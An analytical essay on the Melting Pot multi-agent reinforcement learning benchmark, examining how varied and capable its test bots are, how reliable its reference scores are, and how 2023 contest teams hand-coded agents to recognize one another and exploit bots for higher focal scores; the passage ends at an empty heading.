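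Bots that look the same can also call for opposite responses. Until someone takes their coins, the reciprocators in Coins behave exactly like the bot that always cooperates. The focal player should exploit the bot that always cooperates but cooperate with the reciprocators. Of the seven Coins scenarios, three reward defection and four reward cooperation, so there are two best responses across all seven.

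This count is only a rough guide, because a best response is what an agent should do if it knows which bot it faces and makes no mistakes. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is the best response to a partner that always cooperates. But focal agents don't know which bot they face, and the partner may be a grim reciprocator, which responds to defection by defecting for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues therefore call conditional cooperation a reasonable strategy even where defection would earn more.

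Agents also make mistakes, and two bots with the same best response can punish those mistakes differently. Suppose an agent in Coins cooperates but takes one wrong coin every 150 steps. The generous reciprocator never retaliates, because it tolerates two wrong coins in any 150 steps. The harsh one retaliates for 100 steps after each mistake, or two thirds of the time. Bots that differ only in a threshold can test how reliably an agent applies a skill, but they don't test a new skill.

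The best response also depends on the game. A tit-for-tat bot repeats its partner's last move, and version 2.0 has such bots in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. If the focal player alternates between the two moves, it gets the higher and the lower of the unequal payoffs in turn:

| Game | Always the cooperative move | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 |
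| Chicken | 3 | (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 |

Against this kind of bot, the focal player should keep cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma but alternate in Chicken. Designers can therefore get more variety out of one kind of bot by using it in several games.

### An inventory of four games

Most of the bots in version 2.0's social dilemmas are of seven kinds: unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, specialists in one resource, conditional cooperators, turn-takers, aggressors and inactive bots. The table shows how many of each kind there are in the four games of the 2023 contest. Version 2.0 has 22 scenarios for these games, the same number that the contest made public.

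| Game | Scenarios | Kinds of bots (number of scenarios) | Scenarios with several bots | Of these, all bots of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 9 | Unconditional cooperators (1), free riders (1), turn-takers (2), conditional cooperators (5) | 6 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (eight players) | 6 | Unconditional cooperators (2), unconditional defectors (1), grim reciprocators (3) | 5 | 5 |
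| Territory: Rooms | 4 | Aggressors (2), inactive bots (2) | 2 | 2 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | Green planters (1), red planters (1), planters of either color (1) | 3 | 2 |

In 15 of the 16 scenarios with several bots, all the bots are of one kind, although in one of the 15 they are grim reciprocators that differ in whether they retaliate after one, two or three defections. A focal player that has learned how one bot behaves therefore usually knows how the rest behave. This makes the tests easier to interpret but unlike most real groups, where a newcomer has to tell helpful people from unhelpful ones.

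Some other games do test this. In one scenario of Chicken, three focal players meet five bots, each of which always plays hawk or always plays dove, and the focal players have to treat the two kinds differently. Boat Race, Coop Mining and Gift Refinements each have a scenario with one cooperative bot among four uncooperative ones. In Boat Race, players cross a river eight times and need a partner to row with each time. A focal player has only five possible partners, so it could try each once and still have three races left to row with the cooperator.

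Clean Up has the most scenarios of the four games in the table, but its variety shrinks somewhat if one groups them by the response that Agapiou and colleagues recommend. There are about five responses:

- Eat, and leave the cleaning to the unconditional cooperators (one scenario).
- Do all the cleaning, because the free riders won't (one scenario).
- Clean while the turn-takers eat, and eat while they clean (two scenarios).
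- Keep enough players at the river for the conditional cooperators to go on cleaning (four scenarios).
- Get a large group of conditional cooperators started, then stop cleaning (one scenario).

An average over the nine scenarios gives the fourth response four times the weight of the first. A population that works well with conditional cooperators can therefore get a good average even if it handles free riders badly. The weights come from how many variants of each bot the designers made, not from how often agents will meet such partners.

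The partners in the ten scenarios of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma look more varied. They include cooperators, defectors, grim reciprocators, tit-for-tat players with and without occasional slips, a partner that turns from cooperation to defection, and partners that exploit the focal player until it punishes them. Going by the scenario descriptions, however, a strategy that cooperates first, defects after the partner defects, and forgives now and then would do well with nearly all of them. Its main weakness is that it would never exploit the partners that always cooperate.

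The ten scenarios are still useful because they expose different ways of falling short of this strategy. An agent that always cooperates loses to the exploiters, and an agent that never forgives gets stuck in retaliation with the tit-for-tat players that defect by mistake. But an agent could pass all ten with a fixed rule a few lines of code long.

### The case for simple, uniform bots

A bot with one clear habit makes a bad score easier to explain. If four focal players do well without bots in Clean Up but earn almost nothing with three free riders, their cooperation has probably broken down. If the three bots were instead a free rider, a turn-taker and an aggressor, researchers would have to study recordings to find out which one caused the low score.

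Simple bots also let designers build scenarios that differ in only one respect. For example, the two turn-taker scenarios in Clean Up differ only in what the bots do first. If a population does well only when the bots clean first, the difference must come from the opening 200 steps. A randomly generated collection of bots would rarely contain such a pair.

The number of scenarios per game is also less of a problem for the suite's main purpose, comparing training methods. Observations and actions can differ between games, so a policy trained for Clean Up can't necessarily play Territory. Researchers use the same method to train new policies for each game, so the evidence about a method comes from over 250 scenarios in over 50 games. Agapiou and colleagues aimed to make the incentives that players face as diverse as possible.

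This defense doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular population is ready for unfamiliar partners, because only the scenarios of one game are relevant to that question. Many of the 250 scenarios also share a map, a set of rules and a kind of bot, so they aren't all independent evidence about a method.

### The case against

Version 2.0 has about five scenarios per substrate, but two of the cooking games, Forced and Ring, have only two each, one with a skilled chef and one with a less trained version of the same chef. Varying the partner's skill is worthwhile, but neither game tests an agent with a chef that has learned to divide the work differently.

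The bots also do only what their designers thought of. Allelopathic Harvest has berries in three colors, but no scenario has bots that favor blue. Since no player likes blue best in the default game, a blue majority would test whether agents can follow a convention that suits none of them. In Clean Up, players can remove one another from the game with a beam, but none of the nine descriptions mentions a bot that uses it to punish free riders. The worst a free-riding focal player can expect is that the bots stop cleaning. People, or agents the designers didn't anticipate, might well favor blue or punish free riders.

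The bots also come from a narrow range of methods. Most learned with ACB, the renamed A3C, and some with V-MPO. The puppets have the same basic network structure as the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested. ACB and V-MPO were also two of the three algorithms they tested, so the bots' movements and small habits may be more familiar to a focal agent than those of a person or a hand-written program.

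How much the variety of bots matters depends on what a good score measures. Leibo and colleagues write that for a population to do well, its training "should have adequately explored similar behavior" to that of the bots. On this view, the test largely measures whether training happened to cover the behaviours the designers chose. Agents that learned to observe and adapt would do well, but so would agents whose training partners had passed through phases such as free riding and turn-taking. With only a few kinds of bot, it is hard to tell which of these explains a good score.

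The 2023 contest shows that a larger test set can still closely resemble a smaller one. It had 22 public scenarios and 51 hidden ones. Trivedi and colleagues designed the hidden scenarios to be similar to the public ones in the respects they considered relevant, and they reused bots from the two Melting Pot papers or made new ones by the same process. They later found that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had anticipated, and recommended more varied scenarios for the future.

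Some similarity between the public and hidden bots was fair to the entrants, who needed to know what sort of skills the contest would test. But entrants could study the public bots closely, and a hidden bot that differs from a public one by a single threshold is not very unfamiliar. Trivedi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the similarity may have helped teams rank highly by excelling in only a few of the games.

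### Choosing partners by their best responses

Researchers who study purely cooperative games have found a way to measure variety. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners in *Overcooked* and a football game. The toolkit generates many candidate partners, then keeps a subset whose best responses differ as much as possible.

The procedure works as follows:

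1. The program draws a random set of bonuses and penalties for events in the game, such as picking up a plate. It limits how many events count and how large the bonuses can be.
2. A candidate partner trains on the game's reward plus these bonuses. A second agent trains alongside it on the game's reward alone and becomes an approximate best response to it.
3. The program counts how often each event happens when the two play together. The average counts form a list of numbers, $\theta_i$, that describes the best response to candidate *i*.
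4. For every pair of candidates, the program multiplies the matching entries of their lists and adds up the products. The results form a table *K*, the similarity matrix.
5. The *best-response diversity* of a set of partners is the determinant of this matrix:

$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$$

The program samples many subsets, favoring those with larger determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. It then adds earlier versions of the chosen partners so that the test also covers different levels of skill. The best responses earn about half as much with these earlier versions.

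An invented example from Clean Up shows what the determinant does. Suppose the only events are cleaning the river and eating an apple, and the best responses to three groups of bots have these counts, in tens:

- unconditional cooperators: (0, 10)
- conditional cooperators that need only a start: (1, 9)
- free riders: (8, 4)

For the unconditional and conditional cooperators, the determinant is 100 × 82 − 90² = 100. For the unconditional cooperators and free riders, it is 100 × 80 − 40² = 6,400. The best responses to the first pair are nearly the same, so the program would select the second pair. If two best responses had identical counts, the determinant would be zero.

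Wang and colleagues compared this with the more obvious approach of choosing partners whose own behaviour differs. Their method produced sets with more diverse best responses. This is expected, since the method selects for that diversity, but it does show that choosing partners who behave differently is not enough.

ZSC-Eval's comparison with human players is better evidence that the choice of partners matters. It ranked five training methods by how well their agents did with people in the Counter Circuit kitchen, then repeated the ranking with different sets of artificial partners. The ranking with ZSC-Eval's own partners matched the human one exactly. With partners from ordinary self-play, the rank correlation was only 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, and the methods that ranked first and fourth with people swapped places.

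In a second kitchen, Coordination Ring, the correlations were 0.90 for ZSC-Eval's partners and 0.70 for the self-play partners. Models trained to imitate people also reached 0.90. With five methods, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, so these figures can't distinguish good partner sets from slightly better ones. They do show that a poorly chosen set can put the methods in nearly the wrong order.

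Best-response diversity counts events but ignores when they happen. It would treat Clean Up's two kinds of turn-taker as near duplicates, even though they expose different mistakes in the agents being tested, because the best responses to them would involve about the same amount of cleaning and eating. The determinant is also always zero if a set has more partners than there are kinds of event, however varied the partners are.

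Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events takes careful manual work and a thorough understanding of the game, and that the list is hard to make complete. Their designers have to think of the events that make up behaviour, while Melting Pot's designers have to think of each whole behaviour. Random combinations of events can therefore produce partners that nobody had in mind, but not a habit that involves an event nobody listed.

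More varied partners also don't help much if the game requires the same behavior from a player whoever the partner is. Wang and colleagues found that in two of the standard kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the test did not distinguish between the training methods, and even self-play did well. Melting Pot has its own versions of both kitchens.

### Checking whether a test set is really different

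Test partners can vary among themselves and still resemble the training partners, so researchers need to check for that too. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports three such checks, all run in Coordination Ring. The paper's agent, also called CooT, adapts to a partner by taking its last five episodes with that partner as input, without further training. It learned from games between 36 partners and their best responders, and its designers chose the test partners with the ZSC-Eval procedure.

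In the first check, the researchers took the best responder trained for each partner and paired it with the other partners, including those from the other set. Only the original pairs earned high returns, so an agent that had simply memorized responses to its training partners would have done badly in the test.

This check comes closest to the definition of useful variety, because it is based on responses. But each partner had trained together with its best responder, and such pairs often develop arbitrary habits, so even two partners with identical preferences could fail to work with each other's best responders. To rule this out, the researchers could separately train two best responders for the same fully trained partner and see whether the two responders are interchangeable.

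The second check compared how the training and test partners would act in 10,000 sampled game states. The researchers measured the difference with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero if two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. The average was 0.331 between training and test partners, and 0.298 between a random policy and the test partners. The researchers conclude that the training partners are less like the test partners than a random policy is.

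That is less impressive than it sounds, because a random policy is never very far from any other policy. *Overcooked* has six actions. With natural logarithms, a policy that always takes one action has a divergence of about 0.45 from a policy that chooses evenly among all six, and 0.69 from a policy that always takes a different action. Any two policies that each strongly favor one action at a time, but often disagree on which, can therefore be further from each other than from a random one. The check also compares only the partners' actions, and partners can act differently without requiring different responses.

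In the third check, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with two other sets of partners, drawn at random instead of selected for diversity. The table gives the mean returns of CooT and three other methods. BC imitates the best responders, and HSP and MEP train an agent with a varied population of partners.

| Method | Selected for diversity | First random set | Second random set |
|---|---|---|---|
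| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| BC | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |

The researchers describe the relative performance as stable. BC comes last every time, but CooT moves from third place to second to first. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs (the standard deviation for CooT in the last column is 12.9). The table supports ranking BC last, but the order of the other three may depend on the choice of partners.

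Selecting for diversity can also include partners that are useless as a test. In three of the five kitchens used for CooT, the selected set included one partner with which even the best responder earned nothing. The researchers excluded these partners when comparing returns with those of the best responders.

### Has anyone measured Melting Pot's bots?

Nobody seems to have applied these measures to Melting Pot's official bots. The closest case is *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, which uses both kinds of test. The researchers built 24 candidate partners for each kitchen in Burrito, a cooperative cooking game, and selected 12 that behaved differently from one another. They used three official bots for Melting Pot's Coop Mining and reported no comparable selection.

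Melting Pot's method already includes much of the work needed for such a measurement. The exploiters, which DeepMind trained on individual test scenarios, are approximate best responses, and the games record the events that ZSC-Eval would count. Researchers could compare the exploiters' event counts, or move an exploiter to another scenario with the same number of focal players. If it earns as much there as the exploiter trained for that scenario, the two scenarios probably test much the same thing. In Coins, for example, an exploiter trained with the bot that always cooperates should also do well with the bot that always defects, but badly with the reciprocators.

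There would be gaps, because an exploiter that has learned nothing useful can't show what the best response is. Agapiou and colleagues list 11 scenarios, including the one with free riders in Clean Up, in which the exploiter did no better than a random agent and for which they report no successful replacement. Resident scenarios are also harder, because several focal players respond to the bots together and there may be more than one good way for them to share the work.

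## Are the bots capable enough for the tests they are used in?

Most of the bots are good enough at simple habits, such as eating apples and never cleaning the river. Bots that have to play a hard game well or work closely with a partner are more doubtful. Some are so strong that an agent can't learn to beat them, some leave the focal players little to do, and some are weak at the skill the game is about.

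A useful bot has to meet three requirements:

1. It carries out the behaviour that its designers intended.
2. It keeps doing so with partners it never trained with.
3. It leaves the focal players a task that they can solve, and that good agents solve better than bad ones.

DeepMind's quality control covers the first requirement and part of the second. For the third, researchers can look at the reference scores of the exploiter and the random agent, but both are less reliable than they seem.

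### Bots can overfit too

Leibo and colleagues write that "the bots must generalize to the focal population". This is difficult, since the bots are themselves trained with reinforcement learning, and the suite exists because such agents often fail with unfamiliar players. If a bot fails with an unfamiliar focal player, that failure is part of the reason for the focal player's low score.

The risk is small for bots whose behaviour hardly depends on other players, such as the altruistic bots in Clean Up. In the 2021 experiments, three exploiters that shared the river with four of these bots collected 722.6 apples each, so the bots evidently kept cleaning beside players they had not trained with.

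Cooking bots depend on their partners much more. In the Impassable kitchen, a selfish V-MPO agent playing with three bots earned 37% less than a player acting at random did. The agent may have blocked the bots' way, but the bots also failed to work around it, whereas a person who kept getting blocked would probably try another route.

In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues describe one skilled chef's policy as very effective if the chef's partner does its part. In the Ring kitchen, the focal player has to walk around the counter in the same direction as the chef to avoid collisions. Some human cooks are this inflexible too, so this is reasonable to test. But the test measures whether the focal player can discover one particular chef's habits, and two good cooks with opposite habits would fail.

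Researchers could check the bots during the test, since the games record events such as cleaning the river or eating an apple. Suppose a bot is scripted to clean throughout, but it cleans 300 times per episode with one focal population and 20 times with another. The second population's score is then little evidence of how well that population deals with altruists.

### How far to trust the exploiter and the random agent

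The exploiter's reward is supposed to show roughly how much a scenario offers, and the random agent's reward is supposed to show how much a player gets without any skill. A large gap between the two suggests that skill matters. If the gap is small, either the scenario has little room for skill or the exploiter has failed to learn.

The exploiter is often a poor upper bound. In about a third of the 2021 scenarios, at least one ordinary population earned more than the exploiter, even though only the exploiter had trained with the bots. Some of these differences are tiny, but in one scenario of Commons Harvest: Closed, selfish V-MPO agents earned 96.8 and the exploiter earned 36.1.

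The random agent can fail as a lower bound, because doing nothing useful is sometimes better than getting in the way. Performance scores run from the worst agent's return to the best agent's return. In the Impassable scenario, V-MPO's 125.0 therefore counts as 0 and the exploiter's 268.9 as 1, which gives the random agent a score of

$$\frac{198.6 - 125.0}{268.9 - 125.0} \approx 0.51$$

Selfish A3C agents earned a return of 211.7, which gives them a score of 0.60. If the random agent's return were the zero point of the scale, they would score only 0.19.

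Territory: Rooms has the same problem as Cooking. In version 2.0, the random agent also beat some of the trained agents in the scenario where all eight bots do nothing, even though a visitor could claim nearly the whole map.

### Why some exploiters learn nothing

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter trained with ACB did no better than the random agent. In five of them, all from the two-player game Running with Scissors in the Matrix: Repeated, they solved the problem by training an exploiter with OPRE instead.

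In these five scenarios, the right choice depends on which opponent the agent has met or on what has just happened. For example, one opponent always plays the move that would have beaten the focal player's last one. A focal player who has just played rock should expect paper and play scissors, then expect rock and play paper, and so on. The ACB exploiter had no such trouble with opponents that always play the same move, where a single fixed response is enough.

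The OPRE exploiter's strong results show that the bots can be beaten. The ordinary populations scored close to random in Running with Scissors, and without the second exploiter nobody could have told whether the agents were too weak or the task was impossible.

Eleven scenarios remain. The published explanation is only that bots can make a task too hard for an agent that starts from nothing, but the descriptions suggest more specific reasons:

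| Scenarios in version 2.0 | Focal players | Bots | Likely reason for the exploiter's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up 1 | Four | Three free riders | The exploiters are too selfish to clean |
| Cooking 2 (Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped, Figure Eight) | One, or five in Figure Eight | One that never moves | Cooking is too hard to learn without extra rewards |
| King of the Hill 0 and 1 | A whole team | The opposing team | The opponents are too strong for a beginner |
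| King of the Hill 3 | One | Teammates and opponents | One beginner can't affect the result enough to learn from it |
| Territory: Inside Out 1 | One | Four aggressors | A player who is hit twice is out for the whole episode |
| Predator Prey: Random Forest 3 | One prey | Five predators, seven prey | The prey rarely survives long enough to eat |
| Commons Harvest: Closed 3 | Five | Two that zap and guard rooms | Selfish harvesting, strong bots, or both |

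The cooking cases are the clearest, because a bot that never moves can't be too strong, so the difficulty must lie in the game. The focal player gets no reward until it has put tomatoes in the pot, put the soup on a plate and delivered it, and a beginner almost never does all of this by chance. The exploiters trained without the optional pseudo-reward for the intermediate steps. Turning it on would probably give a better estimate of the reward a player can earn in the scenario.

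#### Selfishness

In the 2021 version of the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiters collected no apples because they were selfish. Each exploiter learned only from the apples it ate, so it had little reason to clean for the other six players. The highest return, the prosocial V-MPO agents' 28.4, therefore counts as a perfect performance score, although the same agents collected more than six times as many apples in training.

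Leibo and colleagues suggested that exploiters that shared reward within their group might give a better upper bound in such games. A year later, the exploiters for version 2.0 still learned from their individual returns, and they failed again in the same scenario.

Selfishness can't explain the failures in scenarios with only one focal player, such as Territory: Inside Out 1, because that player's reward is the focal group's reward.

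#### Opponents that are too strong

In King of the Hill, the exploiter did exactly as badly against the V-MPO bots as the random agent, while ordinary V-MPO agents came close to a draw. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to when the agents first face skilled opponents. Agents that train with each other all start out clumsy and improve together. An exploiter faces a skilled team from its first episode, so it loses nearly all the time and has few successes to learn from.

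The King of the Hill results don't support this explanation very well, though it is sensible. The exploiter used A3C, and ordinary A3C agents, which had the gentler start, did only about 21 points better over 1,000 steps. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the learning algorithm. The published results don't include an exploiter trained with V-MPO, which would have helped separate the two causes.

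Commons Harvest: Closed offers better evidence. In its 2021 visitor scenario, four focal players join twelve bots that zap others and guard the entrances to rooms full of apples. The exploiter earned 0.0, but selfish A3C agents that had trained only with each other earned 44.0. Both used the same algorithm and learned from their own rewards, so their training partners probably explain the difference in scores. No agent guards a room at the start of ordinary training, so agents have time to discover the apples inside. Each result comes from a single training run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

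### When the exploiter learns only a little

The list for version 2.0 covers only complete failures. It omits exploiters that beat the random agent but miss most of the available reward, which may be a more common problem.

The cooking games from 2021 allow a check, because the bots are good cooks and players evidently get reward for soup that others deliver. In the resident scenario of the Impassable kitchen, where three focal players join one bot, the exploiters earned 34.0 and no ordinary population earned more than 0.3.

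Three focal players who cooked as well as the bots should earn at least about 200, because they and the bot would make a team of four good cooks. The exploiters earned at most about a sixth of that. In the resident scenario of the Passable kitchen, the exploiters earned 118.3, while three bots and a random player could earn 247.8.

In cooperative games, researchers could therefore get a second reference score by putting bots in the focal places. This requires no extra training, and the higher of the two scores would be the better estimate of what is possible. The method would not work in a game like Clean Up if the bots are free riders, because a group of seven free riders gets nothing.

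### Bots that leave nothing to do, and bots that are too easy

Very capable bots can make a test less informative. In the visitor scenario of the Passable kitchen, where one focal player joins three bots, the random agent earned 247.8 and the exploiter 268.0. If the exploiter's score is near the maximum, a perfect focal player would add only about 8% to what the bots produce with the random agent. Two prosocial populations and a selfish one earned between 251.7 and 252.7, so their returns hardly differ from the random agent's, whatever their skill.

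In competitive games, weak bots cause the opposite problem. In Hidden Agenda, a game in version 2.0, four crewmates collect gems while one impostor tries to freeze the crewmates. The players periodically vote on whom to throw out, and only the impostor knows everyone's role. The game should test how well players deceive others and detect deception.

According to Agapiou and colleagues, the impostor bot isn't particularly careful to avoid being seen, and the crewmate bots aren't particularly good at voting or detecting an impostor. A focal impostor may therefore win just by being quick, and focal crewmates may only have to notice an open attack. A good score in these scenarios is weak evidence that an agent can deceive others or detect deception.

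Predator Prey: Open deals with this better by having prey of two difficulty levels. In some scenarios, the predators hunt basic prey, while in others the prey carry their acorns into tall grass, where predators can't follow, and eat them there. A population that catches only the basic prey has probably learned to chase but not to cut off a retreat.

Some bots may not have the weakness their designers had in mind. In the 2021 version of the two-player Running with Scissors, a focal player was supposed to trick a gullible bot into collecting the wrong item. A win against a fully committed opponent could be worth up to 1 point, but the exploiter earned 0.00 against this bot and the best ordinary population earned 0.02. The trick may work, but no agent in the experiments showed that it does.

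### Testing for a skill that no agent has

Bots were harder to make for Commons Harvest: Partnership, where Leibo and colleagues wanted to test whether agents can trust a partner. They needed trustworthy bots, but they knew from earlier work that the agents of the time rarely learned to trust a partner, and they had no trustworthy agents to make the bots from.

Their solution started from the simpler game Commons Harvest: Closed, in which each room has one entrance. An eaten apple grows back with a probability of 2.5% per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.5% if two remain, and 0.1% if one remains. The average waits are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. If none remain, it never grows back. An agent that can keep everyone else out of a room therefore has a reason to harvest with restraint, because stripping a patch would lose it all the patch's future apples. If it expects rivals to strip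 the patch, it has a reason to do so first.

To train a "good partner" for the two-entrance rooms of Partnership, the designers put a row of invisible tiles down the middle of each room and penalized the bot for crossing them. The bot learned to treat the tiles as a wall, so its half of the room resembled a room in Closed, with one entrance and one owner. The bot learned to guard the entrance and spare its apples. It kept behaving this way in the test, after the designers had removed the penalty.

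Such a bot looks like a trustworthy partner to a focal player in the other half. The scenario can therefore test whether the focal player does its share by guarding the second door, harvesting with restraint and not attacking its partner.

The test can't show whether the focal player knows whom to trust, because every good partner is reliable. It also can't show whether an agent can win a partner's trust or repair it after a mistake, since the bot stays on its side out of habit, regardless of what its partner has done. A focal player with the same habit could even pass by treating half of the room as its own, without any idea of partnership.

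The bots are also good partners only to players who get into a room, and in the 2021 version the players had to race for the rooms. This may explain why all six ordinary populations did better among twelve bots that zapped frequently and overharvested than among twelve good partners, even though the description of the scenario with the bad partners says that visitors have no good options. Four selfish V-MPO visitors earned 102.4 each with the bad partners and 35.1 with the good ones. The exploiters earned 224.4 and 44.0.

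Version 2.0 starts two players inside the room. But in the resident scenario with good partners, both are focal players, and Agapiou and colleagues write that cooperating with familiar partners is enough to do well. The two bots start outside, and the focal players do better if they keep the bots out. Only the visitor scenario, with one focal player and six bots, requires cooperation with a stranger.

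Designers can use the same method for other missing skills if they can describe the behavior that shows the skill and find a reward that produces it. In Daycare, for example, a helpful parent bot follows a child and picks the fruit that the child tries to reach. This lets researchers test whether a focal child can show which fruit it wants.

The method doesn't help with solutions that nobody has planned for. In Commons Harvest: Closed, players could take turns in the rooms instead of shutting each other out. Agapiou and colleagues have never seen agents learn this on their own, and they describe the scenarios as if exclusion were the best solution. A focal population that did take turns would meet no bots that would join in.

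### Does Clean Up scenario 7 work as described?

In scenario 7 of Clean Up, two focal players have to get five suspicious reciprocators to clean. According to the description, each of these bots waits until three other players are cleaning. If that is literally true, the bots would never start, because the two focal players are too few, and the focal players would face five free riders.

The exploiter results suggest, but don't prove, that the bots in scenario 7 do start cleaning at least some of the time. The exploiter failed completely in scenario 1, where four focal players face three free riders. If the bots in scenario 7 never cleaned, two focal players would face five free riders, which would be even harder, yet scenario 7 is not on the list of failures.

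The script may still use the lower threshold from 2021, or a bot may occasionally clean by accident. If a bot does this while both focal players are cleaning, the other four bots each see three cleaners and join in.

The description may be wrong, as other descriptions in the benchmark are. Two scenarios of the eight-player Bach or Stravinsky are listed with seven focal players and three bots, which makes ten. Researchers who use scenario 7 should look up the threshold in the code and check whether the bots start before interpreting a low score.

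### Have better bots replaced the old ones?

Leibo and colleagues expected the suite to improve over time as designers used the latest agents to make new bots. This happened once, with version 2.0 in 2022. The new bots for the 2023 contest came from the same process. On their current project page, they promise to extend the suite in the coming years but announce no newer generation of bots. The only news item there is the contest, and the results cited are still those for version 2.0.

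How much the bots' age matters depends on their role. A free rider only has to eat apples and ignore the river, so a bot from 2022 can play the role as well as a new one. New bots would help most in games that the current ones play badly, such as Hidden Agenda, and in cooking, where a more flexible chef could work with partners who have different habits.

Better bots would lower the focal players' scores when they play as opponents, but would usually raise them when they play as partners. Replacing the current bots would make new scores incomparable with those from earlier years, so it would be best to add the better bots in new scenarios and keep the old ones.

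The maximum possible score in a scenario is usually unknown, so it is hard to say whether any agent has reached it. Beating the exploiter doesn't show that an agent has, since ordinary agents did that in many scenarios in 2021. King of the Hill is an exception because a team can earn at most 1 point per step, or 1,000 points in an episode of the 2021 version. The best result there in the 2021 experiments was 627.8, by V-MPO agents against a team of A3C bots.

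In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues called Melting Pot "far from a solved problem" and saw room to improve in the vast majority of scenarios. They based that judgment on standard learning methods of the time, so it is weak evidence of what the best agents of 2026 could do.

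## Does a high focal score mean agents cooperate with strangers?

A high focal score doesn't necessarily mean that agents cooperate with strangers. Focal players can raise their score by cooperating with the bots, but also by cooperating only among themselves and exploiting the bots. The 2023 NeurIPS contest gave teams an incentive to use whichever approach scored higher, because it offered $10,000 in prizes and ranked entries by focal return alone. The winning team programmed its agents to recognize one another and, in one of the four games, to attack everyone else.

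### The contest

The contest organizers wanted to promote "cooperative intelligence", which Trivedi and colleagues informally define as how well an agent can achieve its goals while also benefiting the group, across many environments and partners. The organizers expected the focal score to capture this. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, agents would have to cooperate to earn a high per-capita return, for example by punishing defectors.

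Each team submitted one population for each of four games: Clean Up, Territory: Rooms, Allelopathic Harvest and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. More than 600 people took part. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents for the 22 public scenarios, and 23 teams reached the final ranking on the 51 hidden ones. Each finalist chose up to three submissions, and the best one counted. Each submission normally played 80 episodes in every hidden scenario.

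Under AIcrowd's rules, a submission got 0 in a scenario if it matched the worst baseline from Melting Pot 2.0, and 1 if it matched the best. Submissions could also score below 0 or above 1. The final score was calculated by averaging over the scenarios in each game, then over the four games.

Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1.0. This is hard to do, because a single baseline would have to be the best in every scenario just to reach 1.0. The ranking of teams by focal return also looks reliable. The teams' 95% confidence intervals overlapped very little, and the order held when the organizers discarded the top and bottom quarter of the episodes, although the gaps shrank.

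### How the winning agents recognized each other

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote rules by hand for each game, watched the agents play in various scenarios, and adjusted the rules. In Clean Up, the agents behave as follows:

1. All focal players walk to the west wall and line up side by side.
2. At step 35, the two players nearest the water become cleaners. The others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode.
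3. The first cleaner switches to eating if it has seen at least two other players in the water during the past 20 steps. The second does so if it has seen at least three. Either one also switches if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps.
4. A cleaner that has switched to eating returns to the river after seeing no apples for three steps.

A focal player that doesn't reach the wall in time becomes an extra cleaner. Bots have no reason to join the line, so the players in it at step 35 are almost certainly focal.

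The line harms no one, and the bots also benefit from the clean river. It solves the problem of missing specialists, since all the focal players follow the same rules and their places in the line decide who cleans. Leibo and colleagues had hoped for this kind of division of labour, which the players work out during the test instead of in training.

The rules can still fail with some strangers. An ordinary reciprocator in version 2.0 cleans only if at least two other players do. When it joins the two focal cleaners, the first of them sees two others in the water and leaves. The reciprocator then sees only one other cleaner and leaves too. The second focal cleaner is left alone until the apples run out and the first one comes back.

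In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents treated strangers much worse. Each focal player begins by turning around and firing its claiming beam, which colors walls but hurts nobody. If a neighbor doesn't do the same, the agent classifies it as a bot. A player usually sees only four of the other eight at the start, so focal players also fire the beam whenever they see someone for the first time. If a player fires the beam more than eight times, the agent classifies that player as a bot too, because a focal player has only eight others to signal to.

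The focal players then claim free walls and walls that belong to bots. By step 70 at the latest, they start breaking through walls to reach more walls to claim. If they can reach a bot, they try to shoot it while staying out of its line of fire, using the delay before it can shoot again. In this game, a player who is shot out never returns, and all its walls become free.

Other teams had similar ideas. In Territory: Rooms, team rookie's agents identified themselves by first coloring the middle of each of their four walls. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team wanted its agents to turn themselves blue, a color few players use, but it had mixed up red and blue in the images and didn't notice until the last day.

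Team monkey_king's agents also lined up in Clean Up and counted how many were in the line. If there were two, one ate and the other cleaned when necessary. If there were three, one cleaned all the time and two ate. With four or more, one cleaned all the time, one cleaned when necessary, and the rest ate. Melting Pot doesn't tell agents whether they are residents or visitors, but these agents could work it out from the count, because Clean Up has seven players.

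None of this broke the rules. The organizers banned communication between agents, but allowed them to signal through actions that other players could see.

### Why the score rewards it

Suppose a focal player in Territory: Rooms drives another player out and takes over its room. If the victim was focal, the focal players' total stays the same at best, and it falls if the fight destroys walls. If the victim was a bot, the focal total rises by whatever the room earns, and the bot's loss doesn't appear in the score.

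With eight focal players and one bot, seven of a focal player's eight possible victims belong to its own population. An agent that attacks everyone will therefore mostly damage its own group's score. If it can recognize its own group, it can attack only the bot and keep the peace with the rest. A lone visitor doesn't need to recognize anyone, because everyone else is a bot. This is why recognition matters so much in resident mode. (The same goes for the Prisoner's Dilemma example earlier, where recognition gained six residents 4 points each over seven meetings and gained a lone visitor nothing.)

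The gain per focal player can be small even when the bot loses nearly everything. If eight focal players take over one bot's room and share it equally, each earns at most an eighth more. In a contest, that gain can be enough to overtake another team.

### What the organizers found

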